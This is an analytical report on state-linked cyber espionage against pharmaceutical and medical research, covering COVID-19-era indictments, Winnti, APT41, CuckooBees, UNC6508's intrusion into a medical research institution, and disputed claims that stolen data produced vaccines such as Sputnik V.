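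The COVID-19 allegations are a small part of the indictment and concern four American companies that prosecutors did not name. The details below come from DW's *US charges Chinese hackers with targeting COVID-19 research*, FDAnews' *DOJ Charges Chinese Hackers for Trying to Steal COVID-19 Research* and a TribLive report.

| Company | Date in 2020 | Alleged activity | Timing of the company's announcement |
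|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland biotech working on a vaccine | 25–27 January | Searched for weaknesses in its network | About a week earlier |
| Massachusetts biotech working on a vaccine | 27 January | Reconnaissance of its network | Already publicly known |
| California biotech working on antiviral drugs | 1 February | Searched for weaknesses in its network | One day earlier |
| California company developing test kits | After January | Probed its network | Not reported |

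Law360 noted that the description of the California biotech matches Gilead Sciences, which had announced in late January that it was working with federal agencies to study remdesivir. Gilead declined to comment. If the company is Gilead, hackers linked to China looked for a way into it about two months before hackers linked to Iran sent the false login page to one of its executives.

The indictment, as quoted in BioCentury's *U.S. accuses Chinese government of cyber espionage against COVID-19 vaccine, drug developers* (2020), alleges that the men "researched vulnerabilities in the networks of biotech and other firms" known for COVID-19 work. Researching vulnerabilities means finding out which software a company's servers run and whether any of it has a known flaw. A hacker can do much of this without breaking in. It would have been a natural first step for Li and Dong, who usually got into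 networks through publicly known flaws, some so recent that many users had not yet installed the fix. Prosecutors did not allege that the pair broke into the networks of any of the four companies. TribLive reported that the indictment did not accuse them of successfully stealing coronavirus research, and DW found no indication that they had obtained any.

Other accounts reported the search for weaknesses as theft. Kissick, writing for the legal publication Lawfare, described "the theft of terabytes of COVID-19 research data". Courthouse News reported that the men had stolen intellectual property worth hundreds of millions of dollars from biotech firms developing a vaccine. BioCentury's own summary, just above its accurate quotation, referred to "stealing and attempting to steal" confidential information from companies working on vaccines and treatments.

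The indictment is not evidence that China obtained any vaccine data from these two men. The terabytes of data came from a decade of alleged intrusions into many industries. A hurried reader of the Justice Department's press release could mistakenly connect them with vaccines, because its full title ends with "Including COVID-19 Research" and its first paragraph mentions the terabytes. John Demers, who then led the department's National Security Division, also said that the hacking fed the Chinese Communist Party's hunger for other countries' intellectual property, "including COVID-19 research".

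Prosecutors did allege successful theft from drug research. They charged the pair with conspiring to steal trade secrets, including test results, manufacturing processes and the chemical structures of drugs, from at least eight known victims. A chemical structure is much easier to use than a vaccine recipe because a competent chemist can read it immediately. The two men also broke into a British artificial intelligence company in 2020, according to Anchorage Daily News' *US accuses China of sponsoring criminal hackers targeting coronavirus vaccine research* (2020), which did not report what they took.

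It is unclear who wanted the information on COVID-19. The Justice Department wrote that the defendants acted sometimes for their own gain and sometimes for the MSS, but in its press release it did not attribute the COVID-19 probes to either motive. A freelancer looking for something to sell might search a company's network the day after it announces a promising drug, but so might a hacker whose contact in Guangdong had asked for anything on the new virus.

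### Xu Zewei and the Shanghai bureau

In Xu Zewei's case, prosecutors do describe an order. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu* (2023), an indictment unsealed in July 2025, describes Xu as a general manager at the company Shanghai Powerock Network. It alleges that he worked under two officers of the Shanghai State Security Bureau, the MSS's branch in the city, whom prosecutors identify only by number, and that he supervised hacking by other Powerock employees. According to the indictment, Xu and his co-defendant, Zhang Yu, worked together on "taskings" from the bureau.

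According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu confirmed to a Shanghai officer on about 19 February 2020 that he had broken into the network of a research university in southern Texas. On about 22 February, the officer directed him to get into specific mailboxes belonging to virologists and immunologists doing COVID-19 research for the university. Xu later confirmed to the officer that he had acquired the contents.

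Three days after Xu reported the break-in, the officer told him to take particular mailboxes. The officer may have chosen the university beforehand, or he may have decided what to take only after learning that Xu had broken in. Prosecutors allege that officers directed the hacking as a whole, which favours the first explanation, but they have not published an earlier message that names the university.

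It made sense for the officer to ask for email at that date. No COVID-19 vaccine had yet entered human trials, so there was no proven vaccine design to steal, and the newest knowledge was probably in drafts, early results and messages between colleagues about what to try next. A mailbox would also show what American scientists thought about the outbreak in China, which a security ministry might want to know for reasons unrelated to vaccines. It is unclear from prosecutors' description of the officer's instruction which of these he wanted.

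This is the most detailed public allegation that a state ordered the theft of COVID-19 research. Its weakest part is the evidence that Xu succeeded, which in the published account is his own report to the officer that he had taken the mailboxes. A contractor has an obvious reason to tell a client that the work went well. The university's server logs might confirm the theft, but prosecutors have not released any. They also have not explained how they know what Xu and the officer told each other, though the precise dates suggest that investigators have copies of the messages or a witness who saw them.

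The break-in came almost three months before the FBI and CISA notice, so it may have been one of the compromises the FBI was then investigating. Neither agency has confirmed a connection.

Xu's alleged work for the bureau soon moved beyond medicine. From late 2020, according to prosecutors, he and others exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, which many organisations use to run their email. Microsoft exposed the wider campaign in March 2021 and called the hackers Hafnium. When the Justice Department announced Xu's arrest, Brett Leatherman of the FBI's Cyber Division said the campaign had targeted more than 60,000 American organisations and breached more than 12,700. At an international law firm, the intruders searched stolen mailboxes for terms such as "Chinese sources", "MSS" and "HongKong", which reflect a security service's concern with informants and American policy rather than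 vaccines.

The campaign also reached a second university in southern Texas. Government Technology carried a local report that the hackers had broken into at least two Houston-area universities early in the pandemic to steal medical research. The dates in the indictment only partly support this, because Xu allegedly confirmed the break-in at the second university, part of the Exchange campaign, on about 30 January 2021. Prosecutors have not specified what the intruders took there. Leatherman said the campaign served "to steal additional research", but did not say whose research or on what subject.

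### Arrest, extradition and denials

Italian police arrested Xu in Milan on 3 July 2025 at the request of the United States. Italian newspapers reported that the arrest took place at Malpensa airport, according to *Обвиняемый в кибершпионаже китаец предстанет перед судом в Хьюстоне* (2026), a report on the court papers by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. Italy extradited him on 25 April 2026, and he appeared in court in Houston two days later. Zhang Yu remained at large.

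Unlike most people accused of hacking for China, Xu has appeared in an American court. A trial would require prosecutors to produce the messages between Xu and the officer, and a defence lawyer could challenge them.

RIA Novosti reported that the judge's calendar set a jury trial for 6 July 2026. First trial dates in federal cases are often postponed, so a jury may not have heard the evidence yet. Without a verdict or a guilty plea, the account of the mailboxes remains an allegation.

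Xu's family maintain that he is only a technician at an information company, РИА Новости reported, but the indictment describes him as a general manager who supervised other hackers. Company records and testimony from colleagues could help show which description is right. They would not settle whether he did the hacking, since someone in either job could break into a network.

The Chinese government has long rejected American accusations of state hacking, including the 2014 charges against its military officers. In September 2015, however, China's president promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the competitive advantage of Chinese companies. Because the promise covers only commercial theft, an officer who steals virologists' email to help his own government understand an epidemic may not be breaking it, though he probably is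 if he passes the email to a vaccine manufacturer.

### Front companies and contractors

American prosecutors have described several ways the MSS obtains hackers. The most tightly controlled is a front company that the ministry creates and runs. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Ding Xiaoyang* (2021) charges three officers of the ministry's branch in Hainan, a southern island province, and a hacker they employed. The branch allegedly set up a company called Hainan Xiandun in 2011, which advertised itself as an information security business and gave a university library as its address. The officers allegedly handled performance awards, paid holidays and hacking training. A computer science professor helped manage the payroll, and the officers secretly sponsored hacking competitions at his university to find recruits. They also hired language students to translate what the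 hackers stole.

Medical research was among the company's targets years before COVID-19. According to the indictment, one of the officers kept a file of public documents on the leadership and funding of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in July 2010. In September 2012 the conspirators prepared malware for an American research facility that had begun to publicise its work on an Ebola treatment and vaccine, and installed it there on 1 November. By January 2013 they had access to the network of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, and searched it for the facility's name and for the office that handles biodefence research. In 2015 they looked for information on a vaccine for Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, and on tularemia, a bacterial disease. In December 2017 they were specifically interested in data from nanopores, tiny channels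 used to read DNA, which a university in Washington state had licensed exclusively to one company.

The indictment alleges in general terms that the company's hackers stole data from organisations involved in Ebola research. Its dated entries about the facility, from 2012 to 2017, record the conspirators repeatedly installing and running malware but don't list any stolen files. The same document is far more specific about other thefts, including about 900 files of chemical formulas from a Swiss company and proprietary sonar-related research from a Californian university. The hackers may have taken Ebola data without leaving a record, or prosecutors may have chosen not to describe it. The published entries are much stronger evidence that the hackers were persistently interested in the facility than that they took data from it.

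Powerock appears to have had looser ties to the state. The Justice Department calls it one of many "enabling" companies that hack for the government, and says Xu worked there under the bureau's direction. Prosecutors have described the same market in other cases, including the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Wu Haibo* (2024), which charges ten people with conspiring to commit computer intrusions. That case concerns i-Soon, a company that allegedly sold hacking services to the MSS and China's police ministry.

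According to the Justice Department, contractors sometimes hack without orders. They search widely for vulnerable computers, break in, and then look for information they can sell to the Chinese government, directly or through an intermediary. The department says the government has no interest in much of what they steal, so they sell it to other buyers. This is a prosecutor's generalisation, and the department gave no figures and named no buyers to support it, though Li's attempt to extort money for source code is consistent with it.

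The Hainan defendants are charged with conspiracy to commit economic espionage, which requires a benefit to a foreign government. Li and Dong face a trade-secret charge without that requirement. Xu, whom prosecutors accuse of following an officer's instructions, faces nine counts of fraud, computer crime and identity theft, none involving trade secrets. Prosecutors have not explained why the charges differ. One possible reason is that a trade secret must have economic value and an owner who guards it, and university scientists' correspondence about a new virus might not meet that test even if a foreign state badly wanted it.

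### Ordered and speculative theft

Whether a hacker follows an order or looks for something to sell makes a difference to which research is at risk.

An intelligence officer can direct hackers to information he already knows he wants. The Shanghai officer allegedly asked for particular scientists at one institution, chosen by their research subject. Their email probably had little value on an open market, and a freelancer who found it might have ignored it. A state can also wait longer for results. The Hainan hackers were still installing malware at the Ebola facility in June 2017, almost five years after they first got in, which would make little sense for anyone who needed a quick sale. Good security may delay a state with that much patience, but it doesn't end the state's interest in the research.

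A hacker who steals on speculation, rather than on orders, starts with whatever systems are easy to break into. The victims are therefore organisations that were slow to install a fix, whether or not any ministry knows of them. The hacker looks for material with an obvious price, such as source code, formulas, product designs and chemical structures, and may pass over a large table of unlabelled experimental results because he cannot tell what it is worth and has no scientist to ask. The victim is also more likely to discover the theft, since the hacker may demand a ransom or sell the material to a competitor who uses it openly.

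The Exchange campaign combined the two methods. Xu and his colleagues allegedly broke into many servers, and on about 28 February 2021 he reported his successes to a Shanghai officer, who told him to get a list of other successful intrusions from a second officer. If that is accurate, the bureau was keeping a list of networks its contractors had already broken into. Officers could then choose targets from it, much as the officer had chosen mailboxes a year earlier. This means an organisation that was first hacked indiscriminately could be deliberately targeted some weeks later.

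Publicity seems to have attracted both kinds of attention. Li allegedly examined the California biotech a day after its announcement, and the Ebola facility had begun to promote its work when the Hainan hackers prepared their malware. As in the other cases from 2020, some of this pattern may reflect where investigators were looking. Still, an officer must have heard of a project to order its theft, though a contractor who gets in through an unpatched mail server can come across one that no officer knew about.

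## How long campaigns against pharmaceutical and medical research get in, stay and collect

Hackers also spy on drug companies and medical institutions when there is no emergency, and may spend a year or more inside a network collecting passwords and learning how the organisation works before they copy anything valuable. Security companies and journalists, rather than prosecutors, have described most of these campaigns. They explain in detail how the hackers operated, but often don't name the victim and rarely show what was taken or who ordered it.

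### Winnti at Bayer and Roche

Winnti is the name of both a piece of malware and the hackers who use it. The German public broadcasters BR and NDR published the fullest account of Winnti's victims, *Attacking the Heart of the German Industry*, in July 2019. The hackers seem to have wanted money at first. In 2011 they raised some players' virtual currency balances at Gameforge, a games company in Karlsruhe. By 2014 the same malware was turning up at technology, chemical and pharmaceutical companies. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, told the reporters that at least two groups now seemed to be using it, so finding Winnti on a server does not by itself identify who put it there.

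The reporters found victims in two ways. First, the hackers had written the names of their targets into the malware, presumably to keep track of which network they were in. Moritz Contag, a doctoral student at Ruhr University Bochum, analysed more than 250 versions and extracted the names. Second, staff at Thyssenkrupp, a German industrial company that Winnti had spied on, wrote a tool to detect newer versions, which are very hard to notice because they do nothing on an infected computer until a command arrives. The tool sends a harmless imitation of a command to computers across the internet and records which ones reply. In March 2019, the reporters learned from such a scan that Bayer, the German drug and chemicals company, had Winnti on its network.

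A company's name in the malware shows that the hackers prepared it for that company, and a reply to the scan shows that the malware is running there. Neither shows whether anyone copied files.

Broadcasters reported that hackers had access to Bayer's network from early 2018 until the end of March 2019 (*Bayer victim of a cyber-attack*, 2019). Bayer confirmed a significant hacking attempt but said it had found no data leak. The broadcasters also reported signs of infection and "important analysis" at the start of 2018, so Bayer's security staff may have known about the intruders and watched them for much of that time. Companies do this, sometimes for months, to learn what hackers want. If Bayer did, its statement that it found no leak is more credible than most such statements.

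The reporters had 25 malware files for Roche, the Swiss drug company, and took the number as a sign of how deeply the hackers had penetrated its network. The hackers could also have produced that many files by repeatedly rebuilding the same tool. The reporters did not say when the intrusion happened. Roche told BR and NDR only that it took information security seriously. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Roche confirmed Winnti had affected it and said it had lost no sensitive information.

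No public evidence shows that hackers using the Winnti malware took drug research from Bayer or Roche. But drug companies have a reason to play down a theft, and a company that has kept few logs can truthfully say it found no evidence of one. Thyssenkrupp was more forthcoming and acknowledged that the hackers had taken small sets of data on the construction of industrial plants, though it believed they had missed its research results.

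Winnti's link to China is plausible, but much of the published evidence for it is old. The German Cyber Security Organization, which BASF, Bayer and other large German companies founded, told the broadcasters it had "high confidence" that the Chinese directed Winnti. The reporters' other clues included Chinese characters on a Windows screen at Gameforge and a hacker whom Kaspersky had traced through the malware's code in 2013. American prosecutors charged that hacker in October 2018 over spying on a gas turbine maker, allegedly for a Chinese intelligence service, but security experts attribute that break-in to a different Chinese group. German intelligence staff admitted to a "knowledge gap" for the previous two to three years, which covers the whole Bayer intrusion. A former employee of a European intelligence agency said that anyone planning a hack would be wise to make it look Chinese.

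CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for EU institutions, listed industrial espionage as the likely motive at Bayer and Roche. It took the list of victims from the broadcasters, so its report is not a second investigation.

### What APT41 took from medical companies

The security company Mandiant, then part of FireEye, reported stolen drug research. Its *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation* covers seven years of activity by a group that Mandiant assessed with high confidence to be spying for the Chinese state and also stealing for its own profit. The group's working hours support this assessment. Its attacks on video game companies were most frequent between 6 p.m. and 7 a.m. Chinese time, while its other attacks kept closer to normal working hours.

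Between July 2014 and May 2016, APT41 targeted a medical-device maker that was a subsidiary of a large corporation. The hackers first targeted the parent company, but 30% of the computers they broke into were connected with the subsidiary. Their passwords and imitation web addresses also referred to the subsidiary, so Mandiant inferred that they had been ordered to target it specifically. The hackers installed a keylogger, a program that records what people type. They also stole a digital certificate, which a company uses to prove that its software is genuine, and used it to sign malware for an attack on another victim.

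That victim was a biotech company that another firm was buying. In May 2015 the hackers targeted its personnel data, tax records and papers on the acquisition. Mandiant wrote that the hackers also stole data from clinical trials of drugs the company had developed, academic data and documents on research funding. Mandiant suspected that one operator carried out both intrusions, because the dates overlapped and the hackers used the same keylogger and the stolen certificate.

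Mandiant has made one of the clearest public allegations by a security company that a state-linked group stole drug research, though it named neither company involved and released none of the files. It thought the group chose its targets on specific orders from organisations "with a stake in the healthcare market". A buyer or a rival could use both the acquisition papers and the trial data, so the hackers may have been serving a commercial interest as much as a scientific one.

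Mandiant saw APT41 enter a third healthcare company in 2018 but could not tell what the hackers wanted. HHS, the US health department, reports that the group also targeted an American cancer research facility in 2019.

Mandiant had seen no evidence of APT41 stealing intellectual property since late 2015. It believed that the group, like other Chinese groups, had turned to gathering strategic intelligence and keeping access to networks. The timing fits the Chinese president's promise in September 2015 not to support commercial theft, but Mandiant would also have seen no evidence if the hackers had learned to hide their thefts. Three years after Mandiant's assessment, another security company reported that APT41 had been stealing trade secrets since at least 2019.

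### Operation CuckooBees

That company, Boston-based Cybereason, began investigating in 2021 after a breach at an Asian firm with annual revenue of $5 billion, according to SC Magazine, and found about 30 other attacks. Cybereason's *Operation CuckooBees* attributes the campaign with moderate-to-high confidence to Winnti, which it treats as another name for APT41. The hackers took blueprints, diagrams, formulas and proprietary manufacturing data. They also collected staff emails, account details and descriptions of each company's network, which would help them break in again.

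The hackers got in through flaws, some of them unknown at the time, in the software large companies use to manage their orders, stock and accounts. Cybereason's technical report describes how they then stole administrators' passwords, moved between dozens of machines and packed what they wanted into password-protected archives. One of their first steps was to look for a file associated with Winnti's earlier malware. The investigators thought this might be because the hackers had been in the network before or wanted to avoid infecting the same machine twice.

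Estimates of how much the hackers took vary considerably. Cybereason gave the total as hundreds of gigabytes in its overview, but as "thousands of gigabytes" from dozens of companies in its press release of 4 May 2022 (Cybereason 2022). CBS News valued the theft in its headline, *Chinese hackers took trillions in intellectual property from about 30 multinational companies*. SC Magazine made clear that the trillions were Cybereason's estimate of what the potentially stolen material might be worth, and Cybereason conceded that the economic impact of such theft is hard to determine. These differences matter because Cybereason sells protection against hackers and gains from a large number, though its briefings to the FBI and Justice Department gave it a reason not to invent the campaign.

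CuckooBees is good evidence that hackers can collect industrial secrets for years without the owners noticing, but much weaker evidence that they took pharmaceutical secrets. Cybereason's press release listed biotech and pharmaceuticals among the targeted industries, along with defence, energy and aerospace, but its overview and technical report described the victims only as technology and manufacturing companies. Cybereason identified no drug company and described no stolen drug data. The stolen formulas could have come from a drug maker or a manufacturer of paint or batteries.

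### North Korean hackers and South Korean drug companies

North Korean groups have kept up their interest in drug companies since 2020. In May 2026 the Slovak security company ESET reported that a campaign it calls Operation DreamJob, part of the wider Lazarus Group, had attacked South Korea's newspaper industry in February and its pharmaceutical sector in March. ESET's *APT Activity Report October 2025* (2026) does not name victims or describe any stolen data. ESET based the finding mostly on data from its own products, which outsiders cannot examine.

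Operation DreamJob resembles the approaches fake recruiters made to AstraZeneca in 2020. In March 2026 ESET also found a file that offered a job in New Zealand and concealed malware similar to that used in the South Korean attacks. The method had changed little in six years. But after ESET published a report in October 2025 on the campaign's attacks against European drone makers, the company stopped seeing the malware it had associated with the group, and the hackers began using other programs. Exposing a campaign may therefore force its hackers to replace their tools without ending their interest in the target.

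Healthcare made up 0.8% of the targets of China-aligned groups that ESET recorded between October 2025 and March 2026, and governments made up 52.1%. These figures would not include well-hidden intrusions, but they suggest that medical research is a small, regular part of the work of groups that mostly spy on other governments.

### UNC6508's two years in a medical research institution

On 15 June 2026, Google published the most complete public account of a long intrusion into medical research. It calls the hackers UNC6508. "UNC" stands for "uncategorised", which means that Google's analysts have not yet matched the group to a better-known one. Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026), in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*, report that the group targeted hospitals, academic centres, military health institutions, professional associations and health regulators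 in North America. They found its malware at multiple organisations in the United States and Canada, but describe the whole sequence of events at only one, an unnamed medical research institution.

The hackers got into that institution in September 2023 through a server running REDCap. Hospitals and universities use this software to build study databases and questionnaires, so outside users often need to reach it over the internet. Google could not confirm how the hackers got into the server, but an old version of REDCap that nobody had removed is a likely explanation. REDCap lets administrators keep old versions running alongside the current one, and Google saw the group looking for vulnerable old versions at several organisations. Cybersecurity Dive noted that REDCap's makers issued critical security fixes in 2023.

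The hackers explored the server, collected passwords for its database and left themselves a way back in. Three months later, around December 2023, they installed malware they had written for REDCap. Google does not explain the delay. The hackers may have needed time to adapt the malware, or waited to see whether anyone had noticed the break-in.

Whenever someone logged in to REDCap, the malware recorded the username and password and hid them among ordinary entries in its database. When administrators upgraded REDCap, the malware copied itself into the new version. Upgrading, the usual advice for a server with a known weakness, would therefore not have removed it.

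The hackers collected passwords in this way for more than a year. They then used passwords captured from REDCap to log in to an administrator's account on the institution's wider network. A second login step, such as a code or a physical key, might have stopped them, and Google advises organisations to require one for administrators.

From that account the hackers created a rule in the institution's email system. Many such systems let administrators set rules for messages containing certain words, for example to stop staff from sending confidential data outside the organisation. The hackers' rule secretly sent a blind copy of every matching email to a Gmail account they controlled, so they no longer had to break into individual mailboxes or move files out of the network themselves. Google had not seen a China-linked group use this method before.

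Google observed activity at the institution until November 2025, about 26 months after the first break-in in September 2023, and disabled the Gmail account when it discovered the copying. The hackers reached the administrator's account more than a year after the break-in, so they could have copied emails for at most about 14 months. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* describes them as "secretly stealing data" for more than a year, but Google's dates show that they spent much of their time in the network collecting passwords. Google has not published when the copying began.

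### What UNC6508 was looking for

The rule contained nearly 150 keywords and search terms, according to The Straits Times. They covered military strategy, American operations in the Indo-Pacific, artificial intelligence, uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes and medical research, and included the email addresses and phone numbers of people who worked in these fields. Several terms were misspelled, so Google's analysts thought someone maintained the list by hand.

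Most of the terms concerned defence and technology, which is unexpected in a search of medical institutions' email. Whitsell and colleagues suggest that the hackers may have had targets beyond the medical organisations Google identified, and they may have used the same list of terms for all of them. Military hospitals and medical researchers with defence funding would also have some emails on these subjects.

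The medical search terms that stood out were the names of medical research facilities and the word "chikungunya", the name of a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. An outbreak of the disease began in China's Guangdong province in July 2025, when the hackers had been inside the institution for about 22 months. If the outbreak prompted the search, someone added the word to the list, or wrote the list, after the hackers had gained access to the network. In that case, a government that suddenly needed medical information could have its hackers change their search terms, rather than having to break in first as in early 2020.

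This reading depends on a single word, and because scientists study chikungunya all the time, someone compiling a list of diseases might have included it in any year. Patrick Whitsell, who co-wrote the report, told Cybersecurity Dive that chikungunya research was one of the hackers' targets. The timing makes the outbreak the most natural explanation, but Google published no instruction to the hackers that would confirm it.

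The list shows what the hackers wanted, which investigators in most other cases have to infer from the choice of victim. Google did not report how many emails the rule copied or what was in them. The term "artificial intelligence" is too broad to show an interest in AI models for biology, and it may have been included for military reasons, like most of the list.

Whitsell and colleagues at Google attribute the activity "to UNC6508 with high confidence", meaning they are confident that one group was behind these intrusions. They base this on shared equipment, the same malware on REDCap servers and the same kinds of target. They link the group to China as a separate judgement, mainly because its interests match those of the Chinese state and its behaviour resembles earlier Chinese espionage. They identified no company, officer or agency. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately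 respond to Reuters, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Beijing regularly denies hacking.

Google had an unusual advantage in investigating because it ran the email service that received the stolen messages. Its report recommends some security products that Google sells, but the report is detailed enough that the affected institutions could contradict it if it were wrong.

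### Getting in through the edge of the network

In several of these cases, the intruders started with a system that mattered little in itself. UNC6508 used a server for surveys and study data to reach an administrator's account, and the CuckooBees hackers used business-planning software to reach engineering secrets. Chinese hackers reportedly reached the European Medicines Agency through a German university. Such systems attract intruders because outsiders must be able to connect to them, and security teams may give them less attention than the systems that hold the secrets. Medical research has many of them, since a clinical study can involve dozens of hospitals whose staff need to log in.

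Attackers often get in through internet-facing software, but they also target staff, which keeping servers up to date would not prevent. Attacks on internet-facing software accounted for about a quarter of the initial access methods that ESET recorded for China-aligned groups, and deceptive emails accounted for about two-fifths. North Korean groups have more often approached employees directly.

Once inside, the hackers used real passwords instead of malware where they could. Someone who logs in with a valid password looks like an employee, and most security software is designed to find malicious programs. At Gameforge, nobody noticed the Winnti hackers because they behaved like the company's own administrators most of the time. UNC6508 connected only through US internet addresses, including that of a hijacked home or office router, so that its logins would not appear to come from abroad.

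Reused passwords make it much easier for intruders to move from one system to another. UNC6508 needed only one administrator whose REDCap password also opened an account with greater access. A laboratory can therefore lose its most valuable files, even if they are very well protected, because a staff member used the same password for a questionnaire system.

### Dwell time

Investigators call the period between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. In the best-documented cases, the intruders were active for more than a year.

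| Victim | First and last known activity | Approximate length | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-device maker | July 2014 to May 2016 | 22 months | Mandiant |
| Bayer | Early 2018 to end of March 2019 | Over a year | *Bayer victim of a cyber-attack* |
| Companies in Operation CuckooBees | At least 2019 to 2021 | Around two years, possibly longer | Cybereason |
| Medical research institution | September 2023 to November 2025 | 26 months | Whitsell and colleagues |

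These lengths only approximate dwell times. The start is the earliest trace investigators found, but the intruders could have arrived earlier because older logs may have disappeared. The end is the last known activity, though at Bayer the defenders may have discovered the hackers long before that.

The table is also a poor guide to the typical intrusion, because security companies tend to write long reports about long campaigns. BASF told BR and NDR that it removed Winnti's hackers in July 2015 as they tried to get past its second layer of defence, and Siemens said it quickly stopped them in June 2016. Such short intrusions get brief news coverage at most. Intruders who have never been found, and who may have stayed the longest, can't be counted. The cases do show that a capable group can stay for two years in a large, well-funded organisation.

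A long stay suits research better than most other targets because laboratories keep producing new information. Continuing access gives a spy existing files, the next trial result, the failed experiment and the plan for the following year. It also lets hackers wait for a mistake, as UNC6508 did. But a state in a hurry may accept a higher risk of discovery. Xu Zewei's officer allegedly demanded the contents of particular mailboxes within days of hearing about the break-in.

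### Choosing by person and by keyword

A drug company can hold far more data than anyone could remove without being noticed, and most of it would be useless to an intelligence service. The hackers in these cases therefore chose what to copy by person, as Xu's officer allegedly did, or by subject. UNC6508 did both, using a list that had the names of topics next to people's contact details.

Choosing in this way requires little scientific knowledge. An officer who cannot understand a table of protein measurements can still search for the name of a disease or a well-known professor. It also favours email over laboratory data, since people explain in emails what their results mean. But the method finds only what someone thought to search for, so it would miss an important project under an unfamiliar name unless the project involved one of the people on the list.

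A rule that copies emails would also be a poor way to steal a large file, because email systems usually limit attachments to a few tens of megabytes and even AlphaFold 2's weights are much larger. But Google found that UNC6508 searched stored files as well as email for its keywords, and the group's malware could download any file from the REDCap server. An intruder with those tools could learn from researchers' messages what a laboratory had built, which machine held it and whose password would give access to it.

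## What states gained from stolen pharmaceutical research

In the intrusions described so far, none of the accusers traced a finished medicine or vaccine to stolen files. Even so, American officials often talk as though a thief gains whatever the victim loses. David Shedd, a former intelligence official, testified to a House committee that industrial espionage was "a key variable" in China's rapid economic rise. Keith Alexander, a former director of the NSA, worried that cyber espionage could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history", as the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli recalled in The Washington Post.

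### What a stolen document leaves out

Using stolen knowledge successfully depends mostly on things a hacker cannot copy. The hardest to get is tacit skill, what people know how to do but have never fully written down. A written procedure gives the temperature for growing cells, but an experienced technician also notices when a batch is about to fail and knows what went wrong the last few times.

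Many vaccines and protein drugs also come from living cells, which stolen files can describe but not contain. The thief has to obtain the same cells or develop others, which may behave differently. The thief also needs factory equipment and ingredients, and the ingredient suppliers may be few, may have sold their output to the victim or may need an export licence. Regulators approve a product made by a particular process, so a vaccine made elsewhere with other cells normally needs its own trials, however good the stolen dossier is.

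A conventional drug, made by ordinary chemistry, requires much less of this, though the thief still has to show that its version is safe.

States that wanted foreign technology have often tried to recruit people who knew how to use it, because their skill comes with them. American industrial spies in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries looked for both machines and workers who could run and maintain them. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay 2025) calls insiders the most damaging channel of Chinese economic espionage today. An engineer who changes employers brings years of practice along with any files. Hackers get only the files, although stolen email can make up for some of the missing experience.

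### Was Sputnik V a copy?

On 11 October 2021 the British tabloid The Sun reported that Russian spies had stolen the "blueprint" of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine and that Russia had used it to make its own vaccine, Sputnik V. *Russia furiously denies stealing AstraZeneca 'blueprint' to make Sputnik V COVID-19 vaccine* (Meyer, 2021) says the newspaper attributed this to British security services, who had supposedly told ministers that a foreign agent stole the data "in person". The Sun also linked the theft to the July 2020 advisory on APT29. The advisory cannot corroborate a story about theft in person, because it was about hackers and did not claim that they had stolen any vaccine research.

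No official confirmed the claim that Russian spies stole the blueprint for the Oxford vaccine. AstraZeneca declined to comment, and a British government spokesperson would not discuss intelligence matters. Taylor (2021), in *Minister refuses to deny whether Russian spies 'stole' Oxford vaccine blueprint*, reported that the Home Office minister Damian Hinds spoke only in general terms about states and industrial espionage. Ministers usually decline to discuss intelligence whether a story is true or false, so his refusal to deny the claim is little evidence for it, though some readers took it as a hint.

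The Russian denial included the scientific argument that the two vaccines use different viruses. Both use modified adenoviruses, a kind of virus that causes colds, to carry a coronavirus gene into the patient's cells. AstraZeneca's vaccine uses a chimpanzee adenovirus, while Sputnik V uses two human ones, Ad26 and Ad5, one for each dose. The Sputnik V team added that the vaccine's developer, the Gamaleya institute in Moscow, had already used the same human carriers in vaccines against Ebola in 2017 and MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, in 2019. An institute with that experience had no need to steal a carrier, and a vaccine built on different viruses is not a copy in the ordinary sense.

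But this argument covers only the carrier. *Russian media claim British newspaper has denied Russian spies swiped AstraZeneca's blueprints*, from the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, points out that the argument leaves open whether stolen material helped Gamaleya adapt its carriers to the new disease. The gene was already public, because Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome in January 2020. AstraZeneca's early data on doses and immune responses, or its notes on growing the virus in bulk, would have been more useful. The Insider had no evidence that Gamaleya had used any such material.

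The Insider was responding to Russian television reports that another newspaper, the Daily Express, had withdrawn the story, when it had withdrawn only part of it. In its correction, the Express said the claim that Russia had copied the vaccine was false, and printed a long statement from the Russian fund that sells Sputnik V. A few hours later, the newspaper added a passage to the same page stating that British security services had proof of the theft. The correction therefore did not retract the claim of theft, but the added passage was no better sourced than the original story.

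On the public evidence, Sputnik V is unlikely to be a wholesale copy of AstraZeneca's vaccine. Stolen data may have contributed in a smaller way, but this is unproven and would be hard to detect now, because the two developers began to cooperate openly. BioWorld reported in December 2020 that AstraZeneca was partnering with Russia, and the Sputnik V team says the two ran joint trials of a combination of their vaccines.

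Sputnik V also shows that a working vaccine can be kept out of the markets its maker wants. In February 2021, a peer-reviewed paper in The Lancet confirmed an efficacy of more than 91%. By October, 70 countries had approved the vaccine, but the World Health Organization and the European Medicines Agency had not, and the European Union's ambassador said that Russia kept postponing an inspection. Russia would still have needed that inspection even if it had stolen AstraZeneca's entire file.

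### China's wait for an mRNA vaccine

An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells temporary instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. Countries began approving Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 mRNA vaccine in December 2020. China had been racing to develop its own since early that year, according to Reuters' *China OKs its first mRNA vaccine, from drugmaker CSPC* (2023). It approved its first, made by the Chinese drug company CSPC, on 22 March 2023, more than two years later.

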